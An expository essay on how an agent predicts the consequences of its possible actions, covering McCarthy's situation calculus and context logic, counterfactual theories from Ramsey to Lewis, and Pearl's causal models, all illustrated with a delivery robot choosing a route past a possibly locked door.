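# How an agent predicts the results of its own possible actions, and why the predictions can be wrong

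## Choosing an action by predicting what each one would lead to

An agent is anything that chooses among actions using beliefs about their consequences. A traveller choosing between two trains is an agent in this sense, and so is a chess program that works out where each legal move leads. The agent predicts what would happen if it took each available action, compares the predictions, and takes the action whose consequences it prefers. It has to make these predictions before it acts, from whatever it believes at the time, and they can be wrong even when it reasons without mistakes.

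Computer scientists have studied programs of this kind since the early years of artificial intelligence. *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (McCarthy, 1963) gave a formal theory of situations, causality and the effects of actions, intended for the Advice Taker, a program that was to decide what to do by reasoning. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) listed questions that an intelligent machine should be able to answer from its own model of the world, including "What will happen if I do a certain action?" McCarthy and Hayes expected the machine to answer such questions, though "not always correctly".

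Consider a delivery robot that has to take a parcel across an office building. The short route runs through a door, and the long route avoids it. The times, in minutes, depend on the door:

| | Door unlocked | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 12 |
| Long route | 7 | 7 |

The robot passed the door this morning and saw that it was unlocked. It predicts 4 minutes for the short route and 7 for the long one, so it sets off on the short route.

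### Beliefs, situations and results

A belief is something the agent treats as true when it reasons, such as "the door is unlocked". Beliefs can be false, and the agent reasons from a false belief in the same way as from a true one. An action is something the agent can do, here taking one route or the other. A situation, as McCarthy and Hayes defined it, is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can write down a complete state, so a reasoner works with facts about a situation, such as that the door is unlocked or that the parcel is on the robot's tray. McCarthy and Hayes called anything whose value varies from one situation to another, such as the state of the door, a "fluent".

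The central notion is a function, Result(action, situation), which gives the situation that results when the agent performs the action in that situation. General rules relate the situation before an action to the one after it. Under one rule in the 1969 paper, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from opening it with that key. With enough such rules, an agent can derive facts about situations that nobody has been in yet.

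Some of these situations will never occur. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a Mr. Smith, who has an offer of $250 for his car and will not accept it. The situation in which he sells is partly undefined, since nothing determines what mood he would be in or how quickly he would get back to his office. Smith can still work out enough about it to decide against selling.

Result covers what would follow each action and leaves open which action happens. To fill that gap, McCarthy, in *Actions and Other Events in Situation Calculus*, used a further expression, Occurs(e, s), meaning that event e takes place in situation s, and linked it to the next situation:

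Occurs(e, s) → Next(s) = Result(e, s)

For the delivery robot, Result(short route, now) and Result(long route, now) both have values, and the robot can reason about either, even though only one of them will be the next situation.

### The two-part procedure

The plainest statement of how an agent gets from several results to one action comes from McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, a paper that he went on revising until 2005. He split the mechanism of choice into two parts. One part computes the possible actions and their consequences. The other decides which action is most preferable and does it. For an actor with two possible actions, a1 and a2, the formulas come to this:

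Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and otherwise a2

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

The upper line picks the action. The lower line makes that action the one that takes place.

McCarthy's worked example is "greedy John", who cares only about money. John is in situation S0 and has two actions:

Result(A1, S0) = S1, and Wealth(John, S1) = $2,000,000

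Result(A2, S0) = S2, and Wealth(John, S2) = $1,000,000

Under one more rule, John prefers any situation in which he is richer to any in which he is poorer. Two million is more than one million, so John prefers S1 to S2. Choose therefore returns A1, and John does A1.

To keep the example short, McCarthy left out the axioms establishing that A1 and A2 are exactly the actions available, and the default reasoning that would support those axioms. A real agent cannot leave them out. Its list of options is itself a belief, and it makes no prediction for an action missing from that list, however good the consequences would have been. Sometimes the omission is deliberate. McCarthy observed that people often discard actions with obviously bad consequences before comparing the rest.

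He also tried a version in which the actor has direct preferences among actions, without considering their results. He doubted that this gained anything, because he did not see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between the situations they lead to. If he was right, a good choice depends heavily on good predictions.

Plenty of behaviour involves no prediction. A blink reflex goes straight from stimulus to response, and practice often turns a deliberate choice into an automatic one. Outward behaviour may not reveal whether an agent is predicting. A noughts-and-crosses program can look ahead at the consequences of each move or look up every position in a stored table, and its moves can be the same either way. McCarthy therefore used internal structure as the criterion, but he also proposed an experiment to infer that structure from behaviour. An ape moves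 a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf and down through six baffles. Each baffle deflects the prize one way or the other, and it ends up with either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, it is reasonable to conclude that it works out the prize's path in its head and hasn't just memorised which lever movement goes with each setting.

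### How a deterministic agent can have several options

Given the facts and Greedy John's preferences, the formulas logically imply that he will do A1. It may then seem odd that his reasoning includes a result for A2, which he is certain not to do.

McCarthy explains that the process of deciding is deterministic, but the theory it uses for its calculations is not. John's mechanism has to calculate values for both A1 and A2 to determine which is better. The multiple possibilities are part of the theory he calculates with, so they are consistent with John himself being deterministic.

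McCarthy and Hayes had already given this idea a mechanical form. They work out what one part of a deterministic system can do by cutting the lines that carry its output, feeding in any signals they like at the cut, and seeing what the rest of the system does. In their example, three machines all start in state 0. At each tick, machine 2 adds to its state the number machine 1 sends plus twice the number machine 3 sends. Machine 1 begins by sending a 2, so machine 2 goes from 0 to 2, and because its state never falls, it is never in state 1. But machine 1 can put machine 2 into state 1, because a signal of 1 at the cut would do it. Machine 3 cannot, because the 2 from machine 1 arrives whatever machine 3 sends.

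They held that this sense of "can" is, to a first approximation, the right one for a reasoning program to use about itself. The program has not yet computed what it will do, so it can reasonably treat every output as open. Yudkowsky's essay *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) makes a similar point about planning algorithms. The algorithm has to label its basic actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search. Anything else is reachable if it follows from those actions, so an agent that can throw a rock can break a window.

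McCarthy (2000) summed up this way of choosing as "I can, but I won't", a remark he credited to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. In his formulas, a situation is achievable if a possible action leads to it. If one achievable situation is better than all the others, the agent should take the action that leads to it, and it will not take actions that lead to worse ones. The agent first works out what it can do, then decides what it won't do by comparing the results. An agent that already knew what it wouldn't do before making the comparison would be reasoning about its options quite differently.

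### Approximate situations

The situation S1 in greedy John's theory contains only a sum of money, with no tax bill or angry business partner. McCarthy claimed that, in general, the results an agent computes are "not full states of the world" but members of some space of approximate situations that the agent uses for deciding. He thought that part of the problem of building human-level AI was to invent the kind of thing Result(a, s) should be. Many prediction errors start here, because whatever is missing or wrong in the approximate situation will also be missing or wrong in every conclusion drawn from it.

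In McCarthy's account of acting in the real world, a robot observes a rich situation and derives from it a poor one, whose description is short enough to reason about. It uses the poor theory to infer that some action will advance its goal, then performs that action in the rich world. The action will help if the theory corresponds properly to the world.

In *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*, McCarthy wrote the correspondence between predicted and actual outcomes as an equation. Suppose a robot plans to move block B1 onto block B2. Its theory can express only that one block is on another, while in the world a block always sits at some particular distance from the centre of the block below. One side of the equation is what we get by carrying out the move in the world and then describing the outcome in the robot's terms. The other side is what we get by describing the starting point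 in the robot's terms and applying the robot's own Result function to that description. The plan works if both sides are equal. We can usefully define a true prediction as one that agrees with the actual outcome at the level of detail the agent uses. The robot can therefore predict truly that B1 will end up on B2 without knowing any block's exact displacement.

### Valid reasoning and a false prediction

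The delivery robot chooses a route by a rule close to one McCarthy wrote for a traveller to Scotland. The traveller takes the low road if the arrival time in Result(low road, s) is no later than in Result(high road, s), and otherwise takes the high road. The robot reasons that the door is unlocked and that, if it is, the short route takes 4 minutes. The long route takes 7 minutes, so the robot concludes that the short route is quicker.

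The robot gets to the door and finds it locked. The trip takes 12 minutes.

The robot's prediction was false because one of its premises, "the door is unlocked", had been true in the morning but no longer was. Its rule about the door was correct, and its argument was valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. More careful logic would therefore have led to the same prediction of 4 minutes. The two ways of describing the outcome disagreed before the robot inferred anything, because its description of the starting point was already wrong about the door.

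A prediction can also be true without being valid. If someone had locked the door at noon and unlocked it at one, the robot's prediction of 4 minutes at two o'clock would have been right, partly by luck. A false prediction can still lead to the better choice. If the short route had taken 6 minutes in all with the door locked, the prediction of 4 would have been wrong, but the short route would still have been better. An error leads to a worse choice when it is large enough to change the order of the options. This one was, and the robot took 5 minutes longer than it would have by the long route.

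### Asking before acting and asking afterwards

Before setting out, the robot can ask, "What if I take the short route?" It answers from its present beliefs, and it will learn how good the answer was only if it goes that way. Once it has arrived, 12 minutes later, it can ask, "What if I had taken the long route?" It can no longer choose that route, but it now knows that the door was locked and can use this in its answer. Writers on the subject often use the word "counterfactual" for both questions, though before the choice nobody knows which supposition is contrary to fact.

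After acting, an agent can learn by asking what would have happened otherwise. McCarthy and Hayes wanted their reasoning program to form sentences such as "had I done thus-and-so I would have been successful" and to alter its procedures accordingly. McCarthy later added that such sentences let an agent learn from an experience it did not quite have and would rather not have. For example, a driver who overtakes on a hill can learn from the head-on collision that would have happened if another car had been coming. In a draft, McCarthy (1990) attributed this benefit to approximate theories, which let an agent draw a general statement from a single imagined case.

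The robot still has to draw the right general lesson. It should have taken the long route on this trip, but if it concluded that it should always do so, it would lose 3 minutes every day the door was unlocked. A better lesson would be about how long to trust an observation made in the morning. People do not reliably draw such lessons. In *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences*, Yang and Gerstenberg (2025) asked whether people can improve their model of the world by simulating alternatives to what they have already seen. Their participants came up with safer paths but did not learn a better model.

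### Where the predictions go wrong

The locked door is an example of a stale belief, which was true when the agent formed it but has since become false or doubtful. An agent can also fail because it never knew enough. The robot might not know that opening the door sets off an alarm, or that the corridor behind it is full of furniture. Even an agent that knows well what an action changes needs some way to conclude that everything else stays the same. Logicians call this difficulty the frame problem.

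The remaining source of error is the agent's knowledge of its own choice. To make a prediction, the robot sets up a hypothetical context, a temporary set of assumptions in which it keeps most of its beliefs and adds that it takes a certain route. Suppose it has already worked out, from a description of its own program, that it will take the long route. If it keeps that belief while assuming that it takes the short route, its assumptions contradict each other. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world will select exactly one action, and that it is not obvious what "would happen" if it selected another.

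## Setting up a hypothetical context: which beliefs go in and which conclusions come out

The delivery robot has to keep its reasoning about the short route, its reasoning about the long route, and its actual beliefs separate from one another. McCarthy (1993), in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, proposed a logic that can do this, in which contexts are objects that a program can name and make statements about. McCarthy and Buvac (1997) developed it further in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, which appeared in the collection *Computing Natural Language* (Aliseda, van Glabbeek and Westerstahl, 1998). Many of the examples concern ordinary language, but McCarthy said in an earlier draft, *Reifying Context* (1989), that he expected the main use in AI to be reasoning about the effects of actions.

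### Truth in a context

The basic formula is ist(c, p), which means that the proposition p is true in the context c. McCarthy illustrated it with two men who share the name Holmes. In the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes is a detective and has no wife. In the context of American legal history, Holmes is a Supreme Court justice and has one wife. A program that kept all this in a single list would contradict itself about the number of wives. With contexts, it can hold both of these at once:

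ist(Sherlock Holmes stories, "Holmes has no wife")

ist(US legal history, "Holmes has one wife")

The program asserts these formulas in an outer context too, which McCarthy called c0. It contains whatever the program believes without qualification. For the robot, that includes its beliefs about what is true in each hypothetical context.

A context is a body of assumptions under which someone makes statements. Those statements can be about situations, such as the ones in Result(action, situation), but a context is not itself a situation. In *Reifying Context*, for example, a robot uses the assumptions of a particular context to conclude that walking to the car and then driving will lead to a future situation in which it is at the airport.

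McCarthy wrote assuming(p, c) for a context like c except that p is also assumed. The robot's hypothetical context for the short route is assuming(I take the short route, c0). Questions about the past also need this kind of context. In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) returned to the driver who overtakes on a hill, now with a policeman telling him about the collision he might have had. To understand the remark, a system has to enter a suitable context and reason there about that particular collision, rather than about how often such collisions are fatal.

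### Entering and leaving

McCarthy modelled his rules on natural deduction, a style of proof invented by Gerhard Gentzen. To prove "if A then B", a logician assumes A, derives B with its help, and then drops the assumption, keeping only the conditional. Logicians call this last step discharging the assumption.

Contexts work similarly. If ist(c, p) holds in c0, the program can enter c and write p on its own. If it then derives q inside c, it can leave and write ist(c, q) in c0. McCarthy and Buvac compared entering and leaving to pushing and popping a stack, because the program must always return to the context it came from. They gave two rules for assuming:

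- **Importation:** if "if p then q" holds in c, then q holds in assuming(p, c).
- **Discharge:** if q holds in assuming(p, c), then "if p then q" holds in c.

For example, suppose a person can fly if they have a ticket and are wearing clothes. Inside a context that assumes the clothes, anyone with a ticket can fly, so the traveller can plan the journey without thinking about getting dressed. When the planning is done, discharge restores the condition about clothes.

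Contexts also allow inferences that plain assumptions don't. Suppose that "I am in the office" is true in a context for 5 pm and false in a context for 6 pm. McCarthy could infer that he left the office in between. If we replace the contexts with plain assumptions A and B, we get "if A, I am in the office" and "if B, I am not in the office", from which we can infer only that A and B are not both true. The robot also needs to reason across two contexts, because it has to compare the trip time in one with the trip time in the other.

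### The robot's two contexts, line by line

Let S be the hypothetical context for the short route and L the one for the long route. The robot's reasoning goes as follows:

| Line | Context | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c0 | The door is unlocked | This morning's observation |
| 2 | c0 | If I take the short route and the door is unlocked, the trip takes 4 minutes | General rule |
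| 3 | c0 | If I take the long route, the trip takes 7 minutes | General rule |
| 4 | S | I take the short route | Assumed action |
| 5 | S | The door is unlocked | Inheritance of line 1 |
| 6 | S | If I take the short route and the door is unlocked, the trip takes 4 minutes | Inheritance of line 2 |
| 7 | S | The trip takes 4 minutes | Lines 4, 5 and 6 |
| 8 | c0 | ist(S, the trip takes 4 minutes) | Leaving S |
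| 9 | L | I take the long route | Assumed action |
| 10 | L | If I take the long route, the trip takes 7 minutes | Inheritance of line 3 |
| 11 | L | The trip takes 7 minutes | Lines 9 and 10 |
| 12 | c0 | ist(L, the trip takes 7 minutes) | Leaving L |
| 13 | c0 | The short route is quicker | Lines 8 and 12 |

Until the robot chooses a route, c0 contains no statement about which route it takes or how long the trip takes. It contains only what is true in S and what is true in L, and these don't conflict. The robot now chooses the short route.

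When a conclusion leaves its context, it has to state what the context left implicit. Inside S, "the trip takes 4 minutes" is complete because S has only one route, but outside S the robot has to add "by the short route". Lifting rules relate what is true in one context to what is true in another. McCarthy and Buvac demonstrated them on a small theory of stacked blocks, in which "x is on y" mentions no time or situation. To use this theory where blocks move around, they gave each situation its own context. Outside these contexts, "x is on y in situation s" holds exactly when "x is on y" holds in the context for s.

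Lifting sometimes requires translating words too. In a database of US Air Force bases, "Rome" can mean Rome, New York. A program that lifts a shipping plan from that database into a context of world geography has to change the name, or the cargo may leave from Rome, Italy.

### Inheritance by default

Several lines in the table simply copy a belief from c0. To justify such copying, McCarthy proposed a default rule. One context specialises another if the other involves no more assumptions than it does, so S specialises c0. Applied to the robot, the rule is:

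specializes(S, c0) ∧ ist(c0, p) ∧ ¬ab2(p, S, c0) → ist(S, p)

In words, anything true in the outer context is also true in S unless it is abnormal with respect to S. The program assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal, so the belief about the door goes into S without anyone having to list it. This reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning new information can make the program withdraw a conclusion. If the robot learns that a belief is abnormal, it has to remove from S both that belief and anything derived from it.

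The importation rule has no such exceptions. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever B is true. A robot that believes p therefore believes "if I take the short route, then p", and importation puts p into S. The same argument applies to every belief in c0, so all of them go into S, even those that conflict with the assumed action. An agent that reasons about its own actions must either weaken importation to a default or keep certain beliefs out of c0. McCarthy and Buvac stated both sets of rules without reconciling them, though they warned that their formulas for different applications "aren't always compatible with each other".

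They also proposed a default in the opposite direction, from the specialised context to the more general one, with its own exceptions, called ab1. This default may be reasonable for some contexts but is risky for a supposed action. In *Varieties of Contexts*, Guha and McCarthy (2003) later sorted examples from the literature into four kinds of context and argued that each kind tends to need different lifting rules.

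### Leaks

Suppose the robot assumes that it takes the long route without first leaving context S. In that context, it takes both routes on one trip, which lasts both 4 minutes and 7 minutes. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the robot could prove that the trip takes no time. Each action therefore needs its own context.

A leak that causes no contradiction is harder to notice. Suppose the robot knows that opening the door sets off an alarm. In S, it correctly concludes that the alarm will sound. If this conclusion gets into c0 as an ordinary belief, L will inherit it, and the robot will predict an alarm on the long route too. The alarm then counts equally against both routes, so it doesn't affect the choice. The robot takes the short route to save 3 minutes, even if it would rather travel 3 minutes longer than set off the alarm. The default from specialised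 to general contexts would cause this leak unless the robot marked everything that depends on the assumed action as abnormal.

Some conclusions can safely leave S without a label. For example, while reasoning in S, the robot might infer from the unlocked door that the guard has not yet started his round. This inference doesn't use the assumed action, so the robot could have drawn the same conclusion in c0. To identify these conclusions, the robot needs a record of what each one depends on. McCarthy and Buvac preferred a style of proof in which the system tracks dependence on the context, following Jussi Ketonen's theorem prover EKL.

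### Beliefs that should stay outside

The belief that the agent will act otherwise is the clearest exception to inheritance. If the robot expects to take the long route, it can't keep that expectation in S. But marking this one sentence as abnormal may not be enough. If the robot also believes that it always takes the long route on Fridays and that today is Friday, it will derive the unwanted belief again inside S. One of those two beliefs must also stay outside, and it should be the one about the habit, since the question is about taking the short route today. Leaving out either belief would restore consistency, however, so the robot needs some other basis for choosing between them.

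Other beliefs lose their justification without contradicting anything. Suppose the robot believes that it will pass a charging point this afternoon only because it expects to take the long route, which has one. Once it assumes the short route, it has no reason to believe this. But if it knows nothing about charging points on the short route, the belief is still consistent with everything in S. A check for contradictions would let the belief in, and the robot would predict that it arrives by the short route with a full battery.

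Beliefs about why the robot would take a route are also hard to handle, because whether they should change depends on whether the assumed action counts as evidence or as an intervention.

### Storing beliefs with their reasons

The robot could deal with the charging point if it had stored its reason for the belief. McCarthy proposed that a program's outer context should consist of sentences that include their reasons:

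believe(president(USA) = George Bush, because ...)

The program believes that Bush is President because today's news referred to him as President and he is unlikely to have died or become incapacitated since then. Once the program decides to rely on this belief, it enters an inner context that contains only the simpler sentence, president(USA) = George Bush. Any further conclusion it reaches there must be given a suitable pedigree, meaning a record of where it came from, when the program leaves the context.

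Programs that keep track of the reasons for beliefs already existed, but they usually kept the reasons in a separate database. McCarthy wanted the reasons to be sentences, so that the program could reason about them like any others. He also thought it inadequate to revise beliefs by looking only at the old beliefs and the new one. He suggested that the same method might work on outer sentences, because these include the reasons.

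If the robot stores the reasons for its beliefs, it can check each belief before copying it into S. It finds that "I will pass the charging point" depends on "I take the long route", so it leaves the charging-point belief out of S. It can also leave out anything it derived from that belief.

The door is more awkward, because the robot's reason for believing that it is unlocked has nothing to do with the choice of route. In c0, the full sentence might be:

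believe(the door is unlocked, because I saw it unlocked at 9 this morning and doors here usually stay as they are for a few hours)

The robot copies only "the door is unlocked" into S. At two in the afternoon, the observation is five hours old, but S contains neither the time of the observation nor the assumption about doors, so the robot cannot work out inside S that the belief is doubtful. It derives 4 minutes, as it would have at 9:01.

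McCarthy's example shows how easily this happens. McCarthy and Buvac repeated it in their expanded 1997 notes and kept the words "as we write this", although Bill Clinton had been President since January 1993.

The robot can regain the ability to question whether the door is unlocked in two ways. It can copy the whole reason into S, so that the time and the assumption about doors are available there. Or it can attach the reason to the conclusion when the conclusion leaves S, so that c0 contains "4 minutes by the short route, because I saw the door unlocked at 9". Either way, it can ask whether 9 o'clock is recent enough.

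The delivery robot can also discharge its belief about the door, which means turning it from an assumption into a condition of the prediction. McCarthy and Buvac noted that a program may have to use assuming in reverse, moving from a context that assumes p to one that doesn't. In their example, a program combines the results of two planners into a plan to send equipment from Rome, New York, to Frankfurt via New York City. The plan assumes that this route will get the equipment there on time. They called this a kindness assumption, a robotics term for assuming that things will turn out in our favour. When the delivery becomes urgent, the program moves to a stricter context, in which it has only "if this route is timely, send the equipment this way". It can then look up the flights. In the same way, the robot would go from "4 minutes" to "4 minutes if the door is unlocked, 12 if it is locked",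 which would give it a reason to check the door.

### Alternative courses of events

The event calculus of Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot is another way to build hypothetical contexts. It describes a narrative by stating which events happen at which times, and general rules then determine what is true at each time. In its plain form it covers only events that actually happened, so it can't represent what would have followed from a different action. *Counterfactual Reasoning by Means of a Calculus of Narrative Context* (Nossum and Thielscher, 1999) adds contexts to the event calculus. Each context is one possible course of events and consists of facts about the start and a list of later events.

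In one example, a vase is whole and a turkey is alive at the start, but we aren't told whether a gun is loaded. At time 2 someone shoots the gun at the vase, and at time 3 the vase is broken. Shooting breaks the vase only if the gun is loaded, so the gun was loaded at time 2. No event in the narrative loaded it, so it was loaded from the start. In a separate context where the shot at time 2 is aimed at the turkey, we can't tell whether the turkey would have died, because that context includes no information about whether the gun is loaded.

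Nossum and Thielscher therefore let the contexts share information. Any two contexts agree on everything up to the last time at which their events are the same. Here that is time 1, just before the two shots. The fact that the gun is loaded carries over from the vase context to the turkey context, so the turkey would have died.

This lets an agent learn about one action from the results of another. Suppose the robot's narrative begins at noon, with the state of the door unknown. The robot takes the long route at two o'clock, and on the way it sees from the other side that the door is locked. No event in the narrative locked the door after noon, so the door was already locked at two. The contexts for the two routes agree up to the moment of departure, so the door is also locked in the context for the short route. The robot can conclude that the short route would have taken 12 minutes.

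The sharing rule is also much more definite than inheritance with open-ended exceptions. Both contexts share the facts about the time before the split, so the supposed action counts as a change from outside and not as evidence about the past. They share no facts about the time after the split. If a guard is going to lock the door at 2:01 whichever way the robot goes, someone has to write that event into both contexts. If a context omits it, the robot will predict in that context that the door stays unlocked, because it assumes that only the listed events happen.

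### What McCarthy left unsettled

McCarthy called his proposals incomplete and tentative. He gave examples of contexts but no definition, and expected AI to find several notions of context useful. In a commentary in the same collection, the logician Johan van Benthem doubted that a single notion lay behind all the uses of the word "context". He thought a sceptic about this could still find many of the particular questions worth studying.

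McCarthy and Buvac also left the choice of logic open, saying that they were more attached to their proof about blocks than to any logical system for carrying it out. Buvac and others later developed logics of context, and Hayes (2007), in *Context Mereology*, showed that under a few assumptions, truth in a context can be defined through truth in the context's smallest, pointlike parts.

The practical gaps matter more for an agent choosing between actions. McCarthy and Buvac said that useful default rules for lifting would surely be more complex than their examples, and they gave no general way to decide which beliefs are abnormal. They left open which context a program should start in and how it should decide to add an assumption. They also doubted that programs reasoning on their own would enter and leave contexts as the two had described.

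There is no final outer context in which every assumption is explicit. *Reifying Context* gives the example of a program with Boyle's law built into c0, so that the volume of a gas depends only on its pressure. If the program discovers that temperature matters too, it has to move to a more general context in which the old law is a special case. McCarthy called this transcending a context, and he thought it was an entirely open question when and how a program should do it.

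His rules also treat an action like any other proposition. The robot can form assuming(I take the short route, c0) and assuming(it rained last night, c0) in the same way, although it can bring about only the first.

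## Adding the action: a change made to the world, or evidence about it

When the robot supposes that it takes the short route, it has to decide what else would be different. It can treat taking the route as a change made to the world, so that only the things this influences would be different. Or it can treat taking the route as evidence, and ask what must already be true if it is going that way. If it usually takes the short route when someone has told it that the door is unlocked, supposing that it takes this route gives it a reason to think that the door is unlocked.

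Ordinary speech allows both readings. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Two people stand on a high roof with no safety net below. One says, "If you were to jump, you would die." The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump, there would be a net and she would live. Neither seems to have said anything false. Gallow calls the first claim a causal counterfactual because it holds fixed whatever the jump does not influence, including the missing net. The second claim holds fixed the speaker's wish to live. It backtracks, meaning that it makes an earlier fact (whether there is a net) depend on a later one (whether she jumps).

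Someone deciding whether to jump should use the first reading. It is harder to state a general rule for choosing the right reading in every decision.

### The Ramsey test

In a footnote written in 1929, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described two people arguing over "If p, will q?" when neither is sure whether p is true. They add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue about q on that basis. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. *A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker, 1968) extended it to suppositions that a person believes to be false. The person adds the supposition to their beliefs, changes other beliefs where consistency requires it, and then considers whether q is true.

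Stalnaker first rejected two simpler methods. He imagined a true-or-false survey with the item "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons." Under the material conditional, the "if A then B" of classical logic, anyone sure that China would stay out should mark this true, which is bad reasoning. The second method requires a connection between the two halves, but someone who thinks the United States will use nuclear weapons whatever China does would also mark the item true, and sees no connection. The Ramsey test allows for this case because it leaves unchanged any belief that the supposition does not affect.

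The adjustments are the difficult part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) recounts that Nelson Goodman asked in 1947 which facts we keep when we say that an unstruck match would have lit if someone had struck it. We keep the oxygen and the dryness of the match. But we can't change only the fact that nobody struck it, because we would then also keep the fact that it did not light. Goodman suggested keeping the facts "cotenable" with striking the match, but he could explain these only as the facts that would still have held if someone had struck it, which is itself a counterfactual.

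The robot also faces a limit on how it can store its answers. *Belief revision, epistemic conditionals and the Ramsey test* (Lindström and Rabinowicz, 1992) discusses Peter Gärdenfors's proof that the Ramsey test conflicts with Preservation, the principle that an agent who learns something consistent with its beliefs keeps all of those beliefs. Suppose a parcel is in exactly one of three rooms, A, B or C. One robot has learned that it is in A or B. If it then learned "B or C", it would conclude B, so by the Ramsey test it believes "if B or C, then B". Another robot has learned "A or C", and by the same reasoning believes "if B or C, then C". Both now learn that the parcel is in A. By Preservation, each keeps its conditional. But they now have the same information about the parcel, so each should hold both conditionals, which together imply that if the parcel is in B or C, it is in both rooms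 at once.

Lindström and Rabinowicz examined what happens when either principle is weakened. The safe course for the delivery robot is to recalculate its estimate of "4 minutes by the short route" whenever it learns something relevant, rather than keep it like an ordinary belief.

### The nearest world

Stalnaker's test concerns what a person believes. To say when a conditional is true, he replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way that things could be. A selection function f takes a supposition A and a world w, and returns a world in which A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from w:

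"If A, then B" is true in w exactly when B is true in f(A, w)

If A is already true in w, the function returns w itself. David Lewis developed a similar theory in which several worlds can tie for nearest, and B must be true in all of them.

Suppose the door is in fact unlocked. In the nearest world where the robot takes the short route, the door is still unlocked and the trip takes 4 minutes. In the nearest world where it takes the short route and the door is locked, the trip takes 12 minutes. So adding to the supposition of a true conditional can make it false.

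Chains of conditionals can fail too. In an example from Stalnaker, if J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that a Russian-born Hoover would have been a traitor, because the second conditional is about a Hoover born American. The robot avoids this mistake when it reasons inside a hypothetical context, because the assumed action still holds at every step.

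Lewis at first relied on our ordinary sense of overall similarity to judge which worlds are nearer to ours. Kit Fine objected that if President Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet, he argued, a world where a short circuit stops the missiles is far more similar to ours than one with a war. An agent that judged nearness this way would predict that even its most drastic actions change very little.

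In 1979 Lewis replaced overall similarity with four priorities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists in order:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

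Making Nixon press the button may require a small violation of the laws of nature. A second violation to stop the missiles would make the world only approximately similar to ours afterward, so the nearest world is one where the war happens.

Sidney Morgenbesser supplied a case that these priorities don't handle. Someone declines to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. It seems true that they would have won if they had bet. But the coin landed after they declined, so its landing heads is a particular fact of the kind Lewis gave little weight. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. The natural explanation is that betting doesn't affect how the coin lands. For the same reason, the contexts for both routes should include a guard who will lock the door at 2:01 whatever the robot does, even though he acts after the robot has chosen.

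### Changing one coordinate

McCarthy wanted a theory that a programmer could give to a robot, and he saw no way to do this with Lewis's. McCarthy (1983), in *A Cartesian Product Theory of Counterfactuals*, started from a state described by a list of components. If x, y and z are 3, 4 and 7, then "if x were 5" refers to the state (5, 4, 7). Suppose f is some quantity that depends on the state, whose components are now x₁, …, xₙ. Then:

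"If xᵢ were b, f would be c" means f(x₁, …, b, …, xₙ) = c, with b in place of xᵢ

Costello and McCarthy (1999), in *Useful Counterfactuals*, called these cartesian counterfactuals and modelled them on the way a program assigns a value to a variable. Write a(x, v, s) for state s after setting x to v, and c(x, s) for the contents of x in s. Two equations then capture the idea:

c(x, a(x, v, s)) = v

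c(y, a(x, v, s)) = c(y, s), when y is a different variable from x

In McCarthy's main example, two ski instructors watch a student fall. One says the student would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. The other disagrees and says he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a videotape, they agree that the first was right. McCarthy explained this by a theory the instructors share, in which the outcome depends on the slope and on what the skier does with his joints. The theory takes the skier's movements as inputs rather than predicting them, so the instructors can change one and keep the rest the same.

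The predicted result of a different action depends on how the theory divides the state into components. Suppose the robot leaves at 2:00 by the long route and arrives at 2:07, and we ask what would have happened if it had taken the short route with the door unlocked. If the components are route and departure time, the robot still leaves at 2:00 and arrives at 2:04. If they are route and arrival time, it still arrives at 2:07 but leaves at 2:03. Both calculations are correct, but only the first is useful to a robot that is about to leave.

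McCarthy accepted this dependence. He thought that a theory earns preferred status by accounting for a wide range of experience, as the instructors' theory does, and that we can then treat its counterfactuals as objectively true or false. He thought that looking instead for the nearest world in which the student bent his knees could lead back to a childhood accident, caused by a mosquito that annoyed his father, who was driving. In his 1990 draft, he also noted that cartesian counterfactuals are a special case of the nearest-world theory, with distance measured by the number of components that differ.

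### Pearl's objections

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal models, reviewed *Useful Counterfactuals* in a published online discussion. He agreed that every account of counterfactuals must change one thing and keep others the same, but thought the paper did not explain which things to keep. He proposed keeping the mechanisms, the functions that determine each variable from its causes.

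He illustrated this with a firing squad. A captain gives an order, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. To evaluate "if the first rifleman had not shot, the prisoner would still be dead", Pearl used three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer from the death that the captain gave the order.
2. **Action:** replace the mechanism that made the first rifleman obey the order.
3. **Prediction:** work out what happens under the altered mechanisms.

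The second rifleman still obeys the order, so the prisoner still dies.

Suppose neither rifleman had shot. Whether the prisoner lives then depends on what we keep. If the death is just another component of the state, we can change both shots and leave the death in place, so the prisoner dies with nobody shooting him. If we keep the mechanism by which death depends on the shots, he lives. A cartesian theory also gives the right answer, provided that it defines death as a function of the other components and not as a component itself.

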